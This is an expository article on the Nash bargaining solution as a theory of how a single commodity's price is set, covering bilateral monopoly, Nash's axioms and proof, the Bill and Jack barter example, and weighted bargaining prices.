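# The Nash bargaining solution as a model of how a commodity's price is determined

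## What is a bargaining problem, and why is the price indeterminate?

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for working out what two parties will agree on when both can gain from a deal but they want different terms. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1950. Economists have since applied it to the wages that firms negotiate with unions and to the prices that firms in a supply chain charge one another. For a single commodity, it picks out one price when supply and demand only narrow the price to a range.

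Suppose a seller will accept no less than 4 for a good and a buyer will pay no more than 10. These limits are their reservation prices. The difference between them, 6, is the surplus, or the gains from trade. At a price of 5, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 5. At a price of 9, these gains are reversed. The price divides the surplus without changing its size. If the two cannot agree, neither gains anything.

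Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union as examples. Much trade between large firms also comes close to a bilateral monopoly.

### Why many traders fix a price and two do not

A competitive price is one at which the quantity supplied equals the quantity demanded when everyone takes the price as given. In the example, the buyer wants one unit and the seller offers one unit at every price between 4 and 10, so this condition does not determine a single price.

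The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1888), illustrated the same problem with the sale of a horse. A peasant values the horse at £30, and the neighbour who owns it values it at £10. They will certainly trade at a price between the two valuations, but Böhm-Bawerk could find no economic reason for any particular figure. The price could be £10 1s. or £29 19s. The result would depend on which man had more "dexterity, cunning, obstinacy, power of persuasion". If they were equally skilled, he thought, they would settle at about £20.

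He then added rivals. If a second buyer values the horse at £20, the first has to outbid him, and the price cannot end up below £20. If there are four rival buyers and the keenest would pay up to £28, the price must lie between £28 and £30. In his fullest example, ten buyers face eight sellers, each with a different valuation. At £13 all ten buyers want a horse but only two owners would sell, so the buyers bid against one another. As the price rises, buyers drop out and more owners become willing to sell, until at £21 there are five buyers and five willing sellers. Above £21 10s. a sixth owner would want to sell, and the sellers would begin to undercut one another. The price therefore has to lie between £21 and £21 10s., a range of ten shillings (half a pound), compared with £20 for the isolated pair.

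Traders in Böhm-Bawerk's larger market are limited in what they can demand because there are other people to deal with, not because they are more reasonable than the isolated pair. In the 4-and-10 example, a second buyer with a reservation price of 8 would push the price into the range from 8 to 10. Without that second buyer, the seller and the remaining buyer each have no alternative to a poor price except not trading.

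### Edgeworth's contract curve

A few years earlier, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth had made the point more generally in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881): "Contract without competition is indeterminate". His argument covers deals with more than one term, such as a quantity and a payment, and shows exactly how far the parties' common interest narrows the possible deals.

Edgeworth's example is Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. A contract sets the pay $x$ that Crusoe gives and the labour $y$ that Friday gives. Crusoe's utility, $P(x, y)$, is a number that is higher for contracts he likes better, and $\Pi(x, y)$ is the same for Friday. If the two start from a contract chosen at random, there will usually be some change that both would welcome. They keep making such changes until they reach a contract where none remains, which Edgeworth called a settlement.

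To find the settlements, consider the small changes that would leave Crusoe exactly as well off as before. They lie along a line through the current contract, his line of indifference, and Friday has one too. As long as the two lines cross, there is a direction between them that both men prefer. The search for improvements ends where the lines coincide and the men want to move in opposite directions. The condition for the lines to coincide is

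$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial y} - \frac{\partial P}{\partial y}\frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial x} = 0.$$

This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a curve, which Edgeworth named the contract curve. Neither man will accept a contract that leaves him worse off than having none, so only part of the curve is open to them. At one end of that part, Friday gains nothing by working for Crusoe, and at the other end, Crusoe gains nothing by hiring him. Between the ends, any move along the curve that helps one man hurts the other.

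Suppose that $y$ hours of labour are worth $v(y)$ to Crusoe and cost Friday $c(y)$ in effort, and that both men value pay $x$ one for one. Crusoe's utility is then $P = v(y) - x$, Friday's is $\Pi = x - c(y)$, and Edgeworth's condition reduces to $v'(y) = c'(y)$. Friday should work until one more hour would be worth to Crusoe just what it would cost Friday. This condition does not depend on the pay, so it determines the hours but not the pay. Similarly, in the 4-and-10 example, efficiency requires only that the good change hands, and any price from 4 to 10 meets that requirement.

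Edgeworth saw deadlock as the characteristic evil of such indeterminate contracts, since both parties want a settlement but oppose each other on which one. He also expected more concealment and haggling than in a fully competitive market, because each side gains by hiding the worst price it would accept. He wrote that the missing condition needed to determine the price has to come from competition or ethical motives, and he mentioned arbitration as one solution.

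### Bilateral monopoly before Nash

Economists spent the next several decades on the indeterminacy that Edgeworth had found, mostly in the case of one firm selling an input to another. In 1924 and 1928, the British statistician Arthur Bowley pointed out that even agreeing on a price per unit may not settle the quantity. Toxvaerd explains why in *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* (2025). At any agreed price, the seller wants to supply units until the cost of one more equals the price, while the buyer wants to purchase units until the revenue from one more equals the price. These quantities generally differ, and the two firms cannot both control output.

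The price becomes determinate if one firm names it and the other chooses how much to trade at that price. The economist Knut Wicksell proposed a model of bilateral monopoly with a determinate solution, which most of the literature credits to Bowley. According to Ståhl (1979), it competed for half a century with models in which economic considerations could not determine the price. But as Toxvaerd notes, deciding who names the price amounts to deciding who has the bargaining power, and economists have often made that choice for convenience.

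Two monopolists who bargain over the price and leave the quantity open will generally end up off the contract curve, where some further trade would benefit both. If they bargain over quantity as well, they return to the curve, but the division of the gains is again undetermined. On his HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, Gonçalo Fonseca traces the problem with price-only deals to an 1897 article by Edgeworth.

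Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that for years economists tended to agree that the outcome depended on a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), attributed the outcome to psychological traits that they did not model. Exceptions included the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's theory of concessions (1930). Bargaining ability is a weak explanation because it is hard to observe apart from its results. One can say that the seller was the better bargainer if the price is 9, or that the buyer was if it is 5.

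Nash assumed the problem away. His two bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and each knows the other's preferences in full. These strong idealizations remove every personal difference between the bargainers except in what each wants and how strongly, including how each feels about risk. The outcome must therefore depend on these preferences.

### Measuring what each party wants

To use preferences in this way, Nash needed to put numbers on them. He took his method from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who derived a numerical scale from a person's choices between lotteries. Economists call this expected utility theory.

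Let the seller's utility be 0 for selling at 4 and 1 for selling at 10. To find the utility of selling at 7, we can offer the seller a choice between a sure price of 7 and a lottery that pays 10 with probability $q$ and 4 otherwise. The seller will take the lottery when $q$ is close to 1 and the sure 7 when $q$ is close to 0. At some probability in between, the seller is indifferent, and that probability is the utility of 7. A seller who cares only about the average amount of money will be indifferent at $q = 0.5$. A more cautious seller might be indifferent only at $q = 0.7$, in which case the utility of 7 is 0.7.

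The method works only if the person's choices are consistent. Nash assumes, among other things, that people can rank any two prospects, that their rankings do not go round in circles, and that they are willing to swap one prospect for another they like equally well, even inside a lottery. Given such assumptions, there is a utility function $u$ for which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

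$$u(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B).$$

Here $pA + (1-p)B$ stands for the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise.

The values 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the cautious seller's utility for 7 would have been 4.2, and every choice between lotteries would have been the same. In general, if $u$ describes a person's preferences, then so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Similarly, the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales differ in both their zero and the size of a degree.

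It follows that one cannot compare one person's utility with another's. If a deal gives the seller a utility of 0.7 and the buyer a utility of 0.5, this does not mean that the seller did better, since doubling all the buyer's utilities would represent the same preferences. A rule for dividing the surplus therefore has to give the same division whatever units are used for each person's utility, and "give both parties the same utility" does not.

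### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Once each party has a utility scale, a graph can show the bargaining problem, with the seller's utility on the horizontal axis and the buyer's on the vertical. Each possible agreement is a point on the graph, and the feasible set is all the points the two parties could reach by some agreement, including lotteries. A party's disagreement payoff is the utility it receives if they make no agreement, and the pair of these payoffs is the disagreement point. Since the zero of each scale is arbitrary, Nash sets both disagreement payoffs to zero, which puts the disagreement point at the origin.

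In the 4-and-10 example, suppose that both parties care only about the average amount of money they gain, and measure their utility by that gain. Economists call this transferable utility, because each extra unit of money the buyer pays moves one unit of utility to the seller. A price of 4 gives the seller nothing and the buyer the whole surplus, which is the point (0, 6). A price of 10 is the point (6, 0), and a price of 7 is (3, 3). The prices in between lie on the straight line joining the two ends. No trade is the origin. Tossing a coin between trading at 7 and not trading gives (1.5, 1.5), and other lotteries fill in the rest. Leaving aside prices that one party would refuse, the feasible set is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 6. Its sloping side contains all the efficient agreements, and is Edgeworth's contract curve plotted in utilities instead of pay and hours.

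If one of the parties dislikes risk, the sloping side bulges outward, away from the origin. Suppose the buyer's utility is the square root of the money gained, and the seller's is unchanged. The ends of the side are now at about (0, 2.45) and (6, 0), and a price of 7 gives (3, 1.73). A coin toss between a price of 4 and a price of 10 would give the seller the same 3 on average, but the buyer only about 1.22.

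Nash assumes that the feasible set is convex and compact. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries guarantee this, since the parties can agree to choose between any two agreements at random, with whatever probabilities they like. This matters most when goods are indivisible. In Nash's example, two people without money barter nine objects, including a book, a bat and a pen. There are only 512 ways to divide the objects between them, so without lotteries the feasible set would consist of separate points. A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edge, which ensures that any continuous measure reaches a highest value somewhere in the set.

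A bargaining problem, in Nash's sense, consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point, with at least one agreement in the set that would benefit both parties. A solution is a rule that picks one point from every such set. Nash derived his rule from a few conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable rule should meet.

### Four senses of "value"

In the 4-and-10 example, the question of what the commodity is worth has several answers. It is worth 10 to the buyer. Giving it up costs the seller 4, either because it cost that much to make or because the seller has another use for it. Its price might be 7.

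The price need not match what the good is worth to either party, and if both valued it equally they would have no reason to trade. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a horse's owner values it at five casks of wine and another man values it at fifteen. If the horse sells for ten casks, each man gains the equivalent of five. One also cannot infer the two valuations from the price, because a price of 7 is consistent with reservation prices of 4 and 10, but also with 6.90 and 50.

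Nash uses the word "value" in a fourth sense, to mean what the opportunity to bargain is worth to each party. His solution is meant to establish this value. If the seller and the buyer both expect to settle at 7, then meeting the other is worth 3 to each of them, and the seller should be willing to pay up to 3 for an introduction. If they expect to settle at 9, the meeting is worth 5 to the seller and 1 to the buyer. The value is specific to a person in a particular situation, and Nash's theory determines it before the price. In the example, the price is the lowest amount the seller would accept, 4, plus the value of the opportunity to the seller.

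## What does Nash assume, and why does only one outcome satisfy it?

Under Nash's rule, the two parties settle on the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, which economists call the Nash product. A party's gain is its utility minus its disagreement payoff. If the buyer and the seller in the 4-and-10 example both care only about the average amount of money they gain, a price of 5 gives a product of 1 × 5 = 5, and a price of 6 gives 2 × 4 = 8. The highest product is 3 × 3 = 9, at a price of 7.

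Nash started from a few conditions that he thought an agreement between rational people should meet. He proved that only the agreement with the largest product of utilities meets them all, even though people who haggle do not multiply utilities.

### What the idealizations do

Nash assumes that the bargainers are rational, so they will not settle on one agreement if both prefer another. He also assumes that they are equally skilled, which means neither can do better through charm or stubbornness. Finally, they know each other's preferences fully. Both can therefore draw the same graph of the feasible set, and the seller cannot pretend that a reservation price of 4 is really 6. Edgeworth, by contrast, expected bargainers to conceal such information.

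Nash also gives a reason to think the problem has a solution. Each party should go into the talks with a rational expectation of how much it will gain. If the surplus is 6 and both parties expect to gain 4, at least one of them is wrong. The two expectations are rational only if some available agreement would fulfil both, and Nash says the parties would then make that agreement. A single point in the feasible set can therefore represent the solution.

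Nash also assumes, less visibly, that the graph contains everything relevant. If the sale of a horse and the hire of a labourer produce the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, they have the same Nash solution. Custom, need and past effort matter only if they change somebody's utilities. Economists sometimes call this welfarism, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that it has drawn criticism. All the standard rival solutions share the assumption.

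### The four axioms

Let $S$ be a feasible set with the disagreement point at the origin, and let $f(S)$ be the point that a rule $f$ picks from $S$. A point $(u_1, u_2)$ gives the seller a gain of $u_1$ and the buyer a gain of $u_2$.

The efficiency axiom is that if $S$ contains a point that gives both parties more than $(u_1, u_2)$, then $f(S) \neq (u_1, u_2)$. Nash assumes this because each party wants as much utility as it can get from the final bargain. The axiom rules out deadlock, which Edgeworth thought was characteristic of this kind of bargaining.

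The symmetry axiom applies when swapping the two parties leaves $S$ unchanged. If $S$ contains $(b, a)$ whenever it contains $(a, b)$, then $f(S)$ has the form $(c, c)$. Nash regards this as an expression of equal bargaining skill. The parties can gain the same amounts in such a problem, so only a difference in skill could make their outcomes differ.

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine the outcome in the simplest case. When both parties care only about how much money they make on average, the feasible set in the 4-and-10 example is a symmetric triangle, and the only efficient point with equal gains is (3, 3). Böhm-Bawerk reached roughly this result when he guessed that two equally skilled men would trade the horse at about £20. But most feasible sets are not symmetric. If the buyer dislikes risk and the seller does not, the two axioms allow nearly all the efficient agreements.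 Nash needed a way to extend the answer from symmetric sets to the others.

Part of the way is independence of the utility scale. Suppose that $T$ is the set we get from $S$ by multiplying all the seller's utilities by a positive number $a$ and all the buyer's by a positive number $b$. Then

$$f(T) = \big(a f_1(S),\; b f_2(S)\big).$$

The units of utility are arbitrary, so the parties make the same agreement whatever units we use. Nash builds this condition into his utilities, by setting their zero at the disagreement point and leaving their units free, instead of listing it among his assumptions. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, lists it as a separate condition, as do most later writers.

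The last axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If $T$ contains $S$, and $f(T)$ lies in $S$, then $f(S) = f(T)$. Suppose the buyer and the seller would agree on a price of 7, and the government then bans prices above 8. The ban removes some possible agreements but not the one they would have chosen, so according to the axiom they still trade at 7. The axiom would not apply to a ban on prices above 6, because that would remove the agreement itself.

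Nash found this assumption more complicated than the others and offered an argument for it. If two rational people would agree that $f(T)$ is the fair bargain, they should also be willing to make a looser agreement first, which is not to try for any bargain outside $S$. They then face exactly the problem $S$, and they should still end up at $f(T)$. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a simpler intuition, that removing some of an outcome's competitors can only make it easier to justify. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because it is disputed whether the lost alternatives are irrelevant. The ban on prices above 8, for example, reduces the most that the seller could hope for.

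### The proof

Nash's theorem is that exactly one rule satisfies the four axioms:

$$f(S) = \text{the point of } S \text{ with } u_1, u_2 \geq 0 \text{ at which } u_1 u_2 \text{ is largest.}$$

If the disagreement payoffs are $d_1$ and $d_2$ instead of zero, the product becomes $(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$.

We first need to know that there is only one such point. Since $S$ is compact, the product reaches a highest value somewhere in it. Suppose that it did so at two different points, $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, with $ab = a'b' = k$. Since $S$ is convex, it also contains the point halfway between them, where the product is

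$$\frac{a + a'}{2} \cdot \frac{b + b'}{2} = \frac{2k + ab' + a'b}{4}.$$

If the two points are different, $ab'$ and $a'b$ are unequal. Their product is $k^2$, so their sum is more than $2k$. The halfway point would therefore have a product above $k$, which contradicts the assumption that $k$ was the highest.

This rule obeys the axioms. An agreement that gives both parties more has a larger product, so the rule is efficient. If $S$ is symmetric and $(a, b)$ has the largest product, then $(b, a)$ is also in $S$ and has the same product. Only one point has the largest product, so $a = b$. A change of units multiplies every product by the same number, so the same agreement still has the largest product. If we remove other agreements from the set, the chosen agreement still has the largest product.

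Showing that no other rule obeys all four is harder. Let $f$ be any rule that does, and let $S$ be any feasible set. We choose units for the two parties' utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes $(1, 1)$. Independence of the utility scale allows this, because we can change the units back at the end.

In these units, no point of $S$ has coordinates that add up to more than 2. To see why, suppose there were such a point, and write it as $(1 + s, 1 + t)$ with $s + t > 0$. By convexity, $S$ contains every point on the straight line from $(1, 1)$ to this one. If we go a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way, the product is

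$$(1 + \varepsilon s)(1 + \varepsilon t) = 1 + \varepsilon(s + t) + \varepsilon^2 st.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product is greater than 1. This contradicts the assumption that 1 is the largest product in $S$. For example, the point (1.9, 0.3) has a product of 0.57, but its coordinates add up to 2.2. The point a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (1.9, 0.3) is (1.09, 0.93), whose product is about 1.014.

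So $S$ lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$ and touches it at $(1, 1)$. Since $S$ is bounded, we can enclose it in a large square $T$ that has one side along that line and is symmetric about the diagonal $u_1 = u_2$. By symmetry, $f(T)$ lies on the diagonal. Of the points of $T$ on the diagonal, $(1, 1)$ gives both parties the most, so by efficiency $f(T) = (1, 1)$.

This point also lies in $S$, and $T$ contains $S$, so $f(S) = (1, 1)$ by independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the original units, $f(S)$ is the agreement with the largest Nash product.

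The cautious buyer from the 4-and-10 example, whose utility is the square root of the money gained, shows the construction at work. If the seller gains $g$, the buyer's utility is $\sqrt{6 - g}$. The product $g\sqrt{6 - g}$ is largest at $g = 4$, which means a price of 8 and a utility of $\sqrt{2}$ for the buyer. Dividing the seller's utilities by 4 and the buyer's by $\sqrt{2}$ moves this point to $(1, 1)$, and turns the curved edge of the feasible set into $u_2 = \sqrt{3 - 2u_1}$. The edge never rises above the line $u_2 = 2 - u_1$, because

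$$(2 - u_1)^2 - (3 - 2u_1) = (u_1 - 1)^2 \geq 0.$$

In these units the cautious buyer's problem fits inside a symmetric one and shares its best point.

Nash's argument uses convexity twice, and without it the axioms can contradict each other. Suppose two friends would both like to eat out together but prefer different restaurants. One restaurant gives utilities of (2, 1), the other gives (1, 2), and staying at home gives (0, 0). If they cannot toss a coin, these three points are the whole feasible set. The set is symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires an outcome that gives both friends the same utility. Only staying at home does that, and the efficiency axiom rules it out because both friends would be better off at either restaurant. A fair coin toss between the restaurants adds the point (1.5, 1.5), which satisfies both axioms. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* makes the general point that Nash's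 axioms are inconsistent if they have to cover non-convex problems.

### What happens without each axiom

None of the four axioms follows from the others, since for each one there is a rule that breaks it and keeps the rest.

If we drop efficiency, the parties could fail to agree every time. The rule "always pick the disagreement point" is symmetric, does not depend on units, and is unaffected by the removal of other agreements. Roth shows that this is almost the only rule the efficiency axiom excludes. Any rule that satisfies the other three axioms and always gives both parties some gain must be Nash's rule.

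To illustrate his argument, suppose that a rule picks (1.5, 1.5) from the triangle with sides of 6, even though (3, 3) is available. Halving both parties' utilities gives a triangle with sides of 3, from which the rule must pick (0.75, 0.75) by independence of the utility scale. But the small triangle lies inside the large one and contains (1.5, 1.5), so the rule must pick (1.5, 1.5) by independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule cannot pick both points, so rational bargainers who waste some but not all of the surplus must violate one of the independence axioms.

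Without symmetry, a rule may favour one side. For instance, the parties could maximize $u_1^2 u_2$, which in the triangle gives the seller 4 and the buyer 2. The exponents are bargaining weights, and changing them can produce any split of the surplus.

Without the scale axiom, a rule can give both parties the same gain in utility, provided that either party can always give up part of its gain. Economists call this the egalitarian rule. With the cautious buyer, it sets a price of 6, where the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains $\sqrt{4} = 2$. But if we double the buyer's utilities, which changes nothing about the buyer, the price at which the gains are equal rises to about 7.29.

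The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. It satisfies all of Nash's axioms except independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Bill and Jack

Nash's barter example has two people, Bill and Jack. Nash assumes the utility of a collection of objects is the sum of the utilities of the objects in it. The first two columns of numbers below are the utilities Nash gives. The last two convert them to the units used in the proof by dividing Bill's by 12 and Jack's by 5.

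| Object | First owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Bill's ÷ 12 | Jack's ÷ 5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Bill |
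| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Jack |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill receives objects worth 20 to him and gives up objects worth 8, a gain of 12. Jack receives objects worth 9 to him and gives up objects worth 4, a gain of 5. The product of the two gains is 60.

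The rescaled columns show why no other deal has a larger product. In those units Bill and Jack each gain 1, and every object goes to the person who values it more, so no other division, or lottery between divisions, can give them a total gain above 2. Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2 cannot have a product above 1.

In *Barter, efficiency, and money prices* (2018), the economist Fritz Helmedag calls Nash's barter deal "Pareto-inferior" because a different trade would produce a larger total gain. In Nash's deal, Bill gives up a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, for a total of 18 instead of 17.

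That label is a mistake, because a deal is Pareto-inferior if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Jack would be worse off without the ball. The totals of 17 and 18 also have no meaning without money, because, as Nash says, the units of the two utility functions are arbitrary. If we tripled Jack's numbers, the ball would be worth 3 to him and 2 to Bill, and the exchange would no longer look odd.

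An earlier paper, *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange* (Weiß and Helmedag, 2007), explains why Bill gives Jack the ball by comparing the products of their gains. The product is 12 × 5 = 60 if Bill gives up the ball, but 14 × 4 = 56 if he keeps it. Keeping it would increase Bill's gain by a sixth and reduce Jack's by a fifth. Nash's rule compares these proportional changes, and Jack's is larger.

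Helmedag has a better point about how the two might reach the deal. Suppose they swap one object for another, and only when both benefit. Jack will give up the knife only for the book, and he will exchange the pen and the toy for the whip and the bat. He will not accept the ball for anything, since he values it no more than the pen or the toy. The swaps end with gains of 14 for Bill and 4 for Jack, and Bill keeps the ball. To reach Nash's outcome, Bill has to offer a bundle, such as the ball and the bat for the pen. Nash's axioms concern only the final agreement, so they don't establish whether two people who trade piece by piece will reach it.

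### Bill and Jack with money

If Bill and Jack can also pay each other, and each values every object at a fixed sum of money, then their utilities have a common unit. Nash points out that the part of the feasible set in which both gain is then a triangle with two equal sides, so the solution gives both the same profit. Each object goes to whoever would pay more for it, which makes the total profit as large as possible, and the two divide that total equally.

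Bill takes the pen, toy and knife and gives up only the book, which leaves him 18 better off before any payment. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives a book worth 4 to him, so he neither gains nor loses. Bill then pays Jack 9, and each of them gains 9. The Nash product rises from 60 to 81. The whip and the bat are worth 2 each to both men, so who has them does not affect the total gain. If Bill hands them over as well, he pays only 5.

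Helmedag shows that pricing each object halfway between the two valuations gives the same result. The pen then costs 5.50, the toy 2.50, the knife 4 and the book 3. Bill buys the first three for 12 and sells the book for 3, so he again pays a net 9.

The ball now stays with Bill. In the barter deal, he gave it to Jack to transfer utility, but Bill lost 2 units of utility and Jack gained only 1. Money transfers utility without this loss, so the total gain rises by 1.

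Bill, however, gains 9 with money and 12 without it. Weiß and Helmedag ask why he would agree to use money. If the barter deal were already certain and the two bargained only over what money could add, they would split the extra 1 equally and gain 12.5 and 5.5. Nash arrives at 9 each because he assumes that they get nothing if the talks fail. Bill then cannot insist on the barter deal, because Jack can refuse it. Bill did well out of barter because he owned so little that Jack wanted. Even the most generous barter would have given Jack a gain of only 10, and Bill would have lost a lot, but Jack can ask for much more once Bill can pay in cash.

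### A prediction or a fair award

Nash's solution can be read as either a forecast of what two bargainers will do or a recommendation to somebody who has to decide for them. His wording allows both readings, since he describes the solution as the satisfaction that each person "should expect to get" but also calls the agreement a "fair bargain". Kıbrıs attributes the forecast reading to Nash and compares the recommendation reading to the work of an arbitrator. Evidence that people regularly settle on other terms would show that the solution fails as a forecast, but it may still be a good recommendation.

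Whether the solution is read as a forecast or as an arbitrator's rule also affects how convincing the axioms are. Efficiency is attractive on either reading. Independence of the utility scale is more natural in a forecast, because bargainers who care only about their own gains don't care which of them enjoys a unit of money more. An arbitrator may care a great deal about that. In a forecast, symmetry includes the factual claim that the two bargainers are equally skilled, while an arbitrator could adopt it simply as a commitment to treat like cases alike.

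A forecast also needs some account of how the parties reach the outcome. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, therefore derives a solution from a model of the negotiation as well as from axioms.

The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in 1992 that treating Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration is a misunderstanding. Mariotti agrees about the axioms, and finds it hard to see why a fair arbitrator should have to respect independence of irrelevant alternatives. But he thinks the solution itself is fair, and defends it without that axiom.

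His argument relies on a weak test of fairness named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose an arbitrator in the 4-and-10 example sets a price of 8, so the seller gains 4 and the buyer gains 2. Suppose also that a unit of money is worth 1.4 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, although the arbitrator cannot know this. In a common unit, the seller gains 4 and the buyer gains 2.8. At a price of 7, the seller would gain 3 and the buyer 4.2. The better-off party would then have 4.2 instead of 4, and the worse-off party 3 instead of 2.8. The price of 8 is therefore unfair, unless it matters which of the two is the seller.

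Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only rule independent of the utility scale that always passes this test. For any other agreement, there is some rate of exchange between the two parties' utilities at which the arbitrator would have been unfair. The Nash solution passes because swapping the two parties' gains does not change their product. If an alternative gave both parties more after such a swap, its product would be larger, but the Nash solution already has the largest product available.

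The defence depends on the arbitrator not knowing how much money is worth to each party. An arbitrator who knew that money was worth 1.4 times as much to the buyer as to the seller could set a price of 7.50, which gives each party a gain of 3.5 in the common unit. That award also passes the test, and many people would think it fairer than a price of 7.

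## How does the solution become a price and a quantity?

Nash's rule becomes a formula for the price once we write each party's gain in money. Suppose that a seller can supply one unit of a good at a cost of $c$ and that a buyer values it at $v$. At a price of $p$, the seller gains $p - c$ and the buyer gains $v - p$. If the talks fail, the seller will still gain $d_s$ and the buyer $d_b$ from whatever else they do. Both care only about the average amount of money they gain. They then settle on the price that maximizes

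$$(p - c - d_s)^{a}\,(v - p - d_b)^{1-a}.$$

The exponents are the bargaining weights, $a$ for the seller and $1 - a$ for the buyer, with $a$ between 0 and 1. Nash's own solution has $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$. To find the best price, we take the logarithm of this expression and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{a}{p - c - d_s} = \frac{1-a}{v - p - d_b}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Nash price:

$$p = c + d_s + a\,(v - c - d_s - d_b).$$

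The term in brackets is how much more the buyer and seller gain in total by agreeing than they would without a deal. The price covers the seller's cost, the gain it would have made without a deal, and a share $a$ of that joint gain. If the reservation prices are 4 and 10 and neither side would gain anything without a deal, the price is 7 when the weights are equal and 8 when the seller's weight is two thirds.

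With equal weights, an increase in the seller's cost from 4 to 6 raises the price by only 1, because the two parties share the loss. The price also rises by 1 if the buyer's value increases from 10 to 12 or the seller's disagreement payoff increases from 0 to 2. If both disagreement payoffs rise by the same amount, the price stays at 7. An offer from another trader does not always belong in $d_s$ or $d_b$, because an outside option can work differently from income received while the talks are stalled.

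### What is a bargaining weight?

In the formula, a weight is a share of the joint gain. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, interpret it more concretely as a party's chance of winning a lottery for the right to dictate the price. Suppose the seller has a two-thirds chance. The seller would charge 10 and the buyer would pay 4, so on average the seller would gain 4 and the buyer 2. A price of 8 gives them the same gains without the lottery. Anbarci and Sun prove that the Nash solution with a given weight for the seller is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and always leaves both parties at least as well off as a lottery in which the seller's chance of winning equals that weight.

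Harsanyi and Selten (1972) introduced weights in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, which extended Nash's theory to bargainers who do not know each other's preferences. If a seller might have either a low or a high cost, Harsanyi and Selten's version of the Nash product has a separate factor for each possible type of seller, and the exponent on each factor is the probability of that type.

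Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, reached the weighted solutions more simply, by giving up symmetry and keeping Nash's other axioms. He also showed that unequal weights can come from unequal numbers. Suppose two people own the good jointly, split the proceeds equally, and must both consent to the sale. Nash's rule for three people maximizes the product of all three gains. If the owners gain $g$ between them, the product is

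$$\frac{g}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{2}\cdot(6 - g),$$

which is largest at $g = 4$. The price is therefore 8, just as it is for a single seller with a weight of two thirds.

As Anbarci and Sun point out, the earlier axioms describe the whole family of weighted solutions and do not say which weight applies. This creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain prices. If we know the two reservation prices and both disagreement payoffs, we can turn the formula round to find the weight from the price:

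$$a = \frac{p - c - d_s}{v - c - d_s - d_b}.$$

A price of 9 implies a weight of five sixths for the seller, and a price of 5 implies one sixth. Every price between 4 and 10 corresponds to some weight between 0 and 1, so no price in that range could prove the model wrong. If we infer the weight from the price and then use it to explain the same price, it explains no more than the "bargaining ability" of the economists before Nash.

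Weights may also hide mistakes about the disagreement point. In *Discussion of "Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power"*, a set of slides on bargaining between firms, Allan Collard-Wexler remarks that economists use the weight to cover all sorts of reasons why one party controls prices, essentially because their models do not fully specify the disagreement payoffs. For example, a price of 8 could mean that the seller has a weight of two thirds and would gain nothing without a deal, or that the weights are equal and the seller would gain 2 without a deal.

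These two explanations give different predictions if circumstances change and the weight does not. Suppose the buyer's value rises from 10 to 16. The first explanation predicts a price of $4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 12 = 12$, and the second predicts $4 + 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 11$. So we can test a weighted model if we estimate the weight from one set of deals and apply it to another, or if we have independent evidence about where the weight comes from. Many economists trace the weight to patience, though Anbarci and Sun note that models of job search often use unequal weights while assuming that everyone is equally patient.

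### Why caution lowers a party's share

The price formula assumes that neither party minds risk. The cautious buyer in the illustration of Nash's proof paid 8 instead of 7. If the seller is the cautious one, with a utility equal to the square root of the money gained, the Nash product is $\sqrt{p - 4}\,(10 - p)$, which is largest at $p = 6$. The seller's caution therefore lowers the price from 7 to 6.

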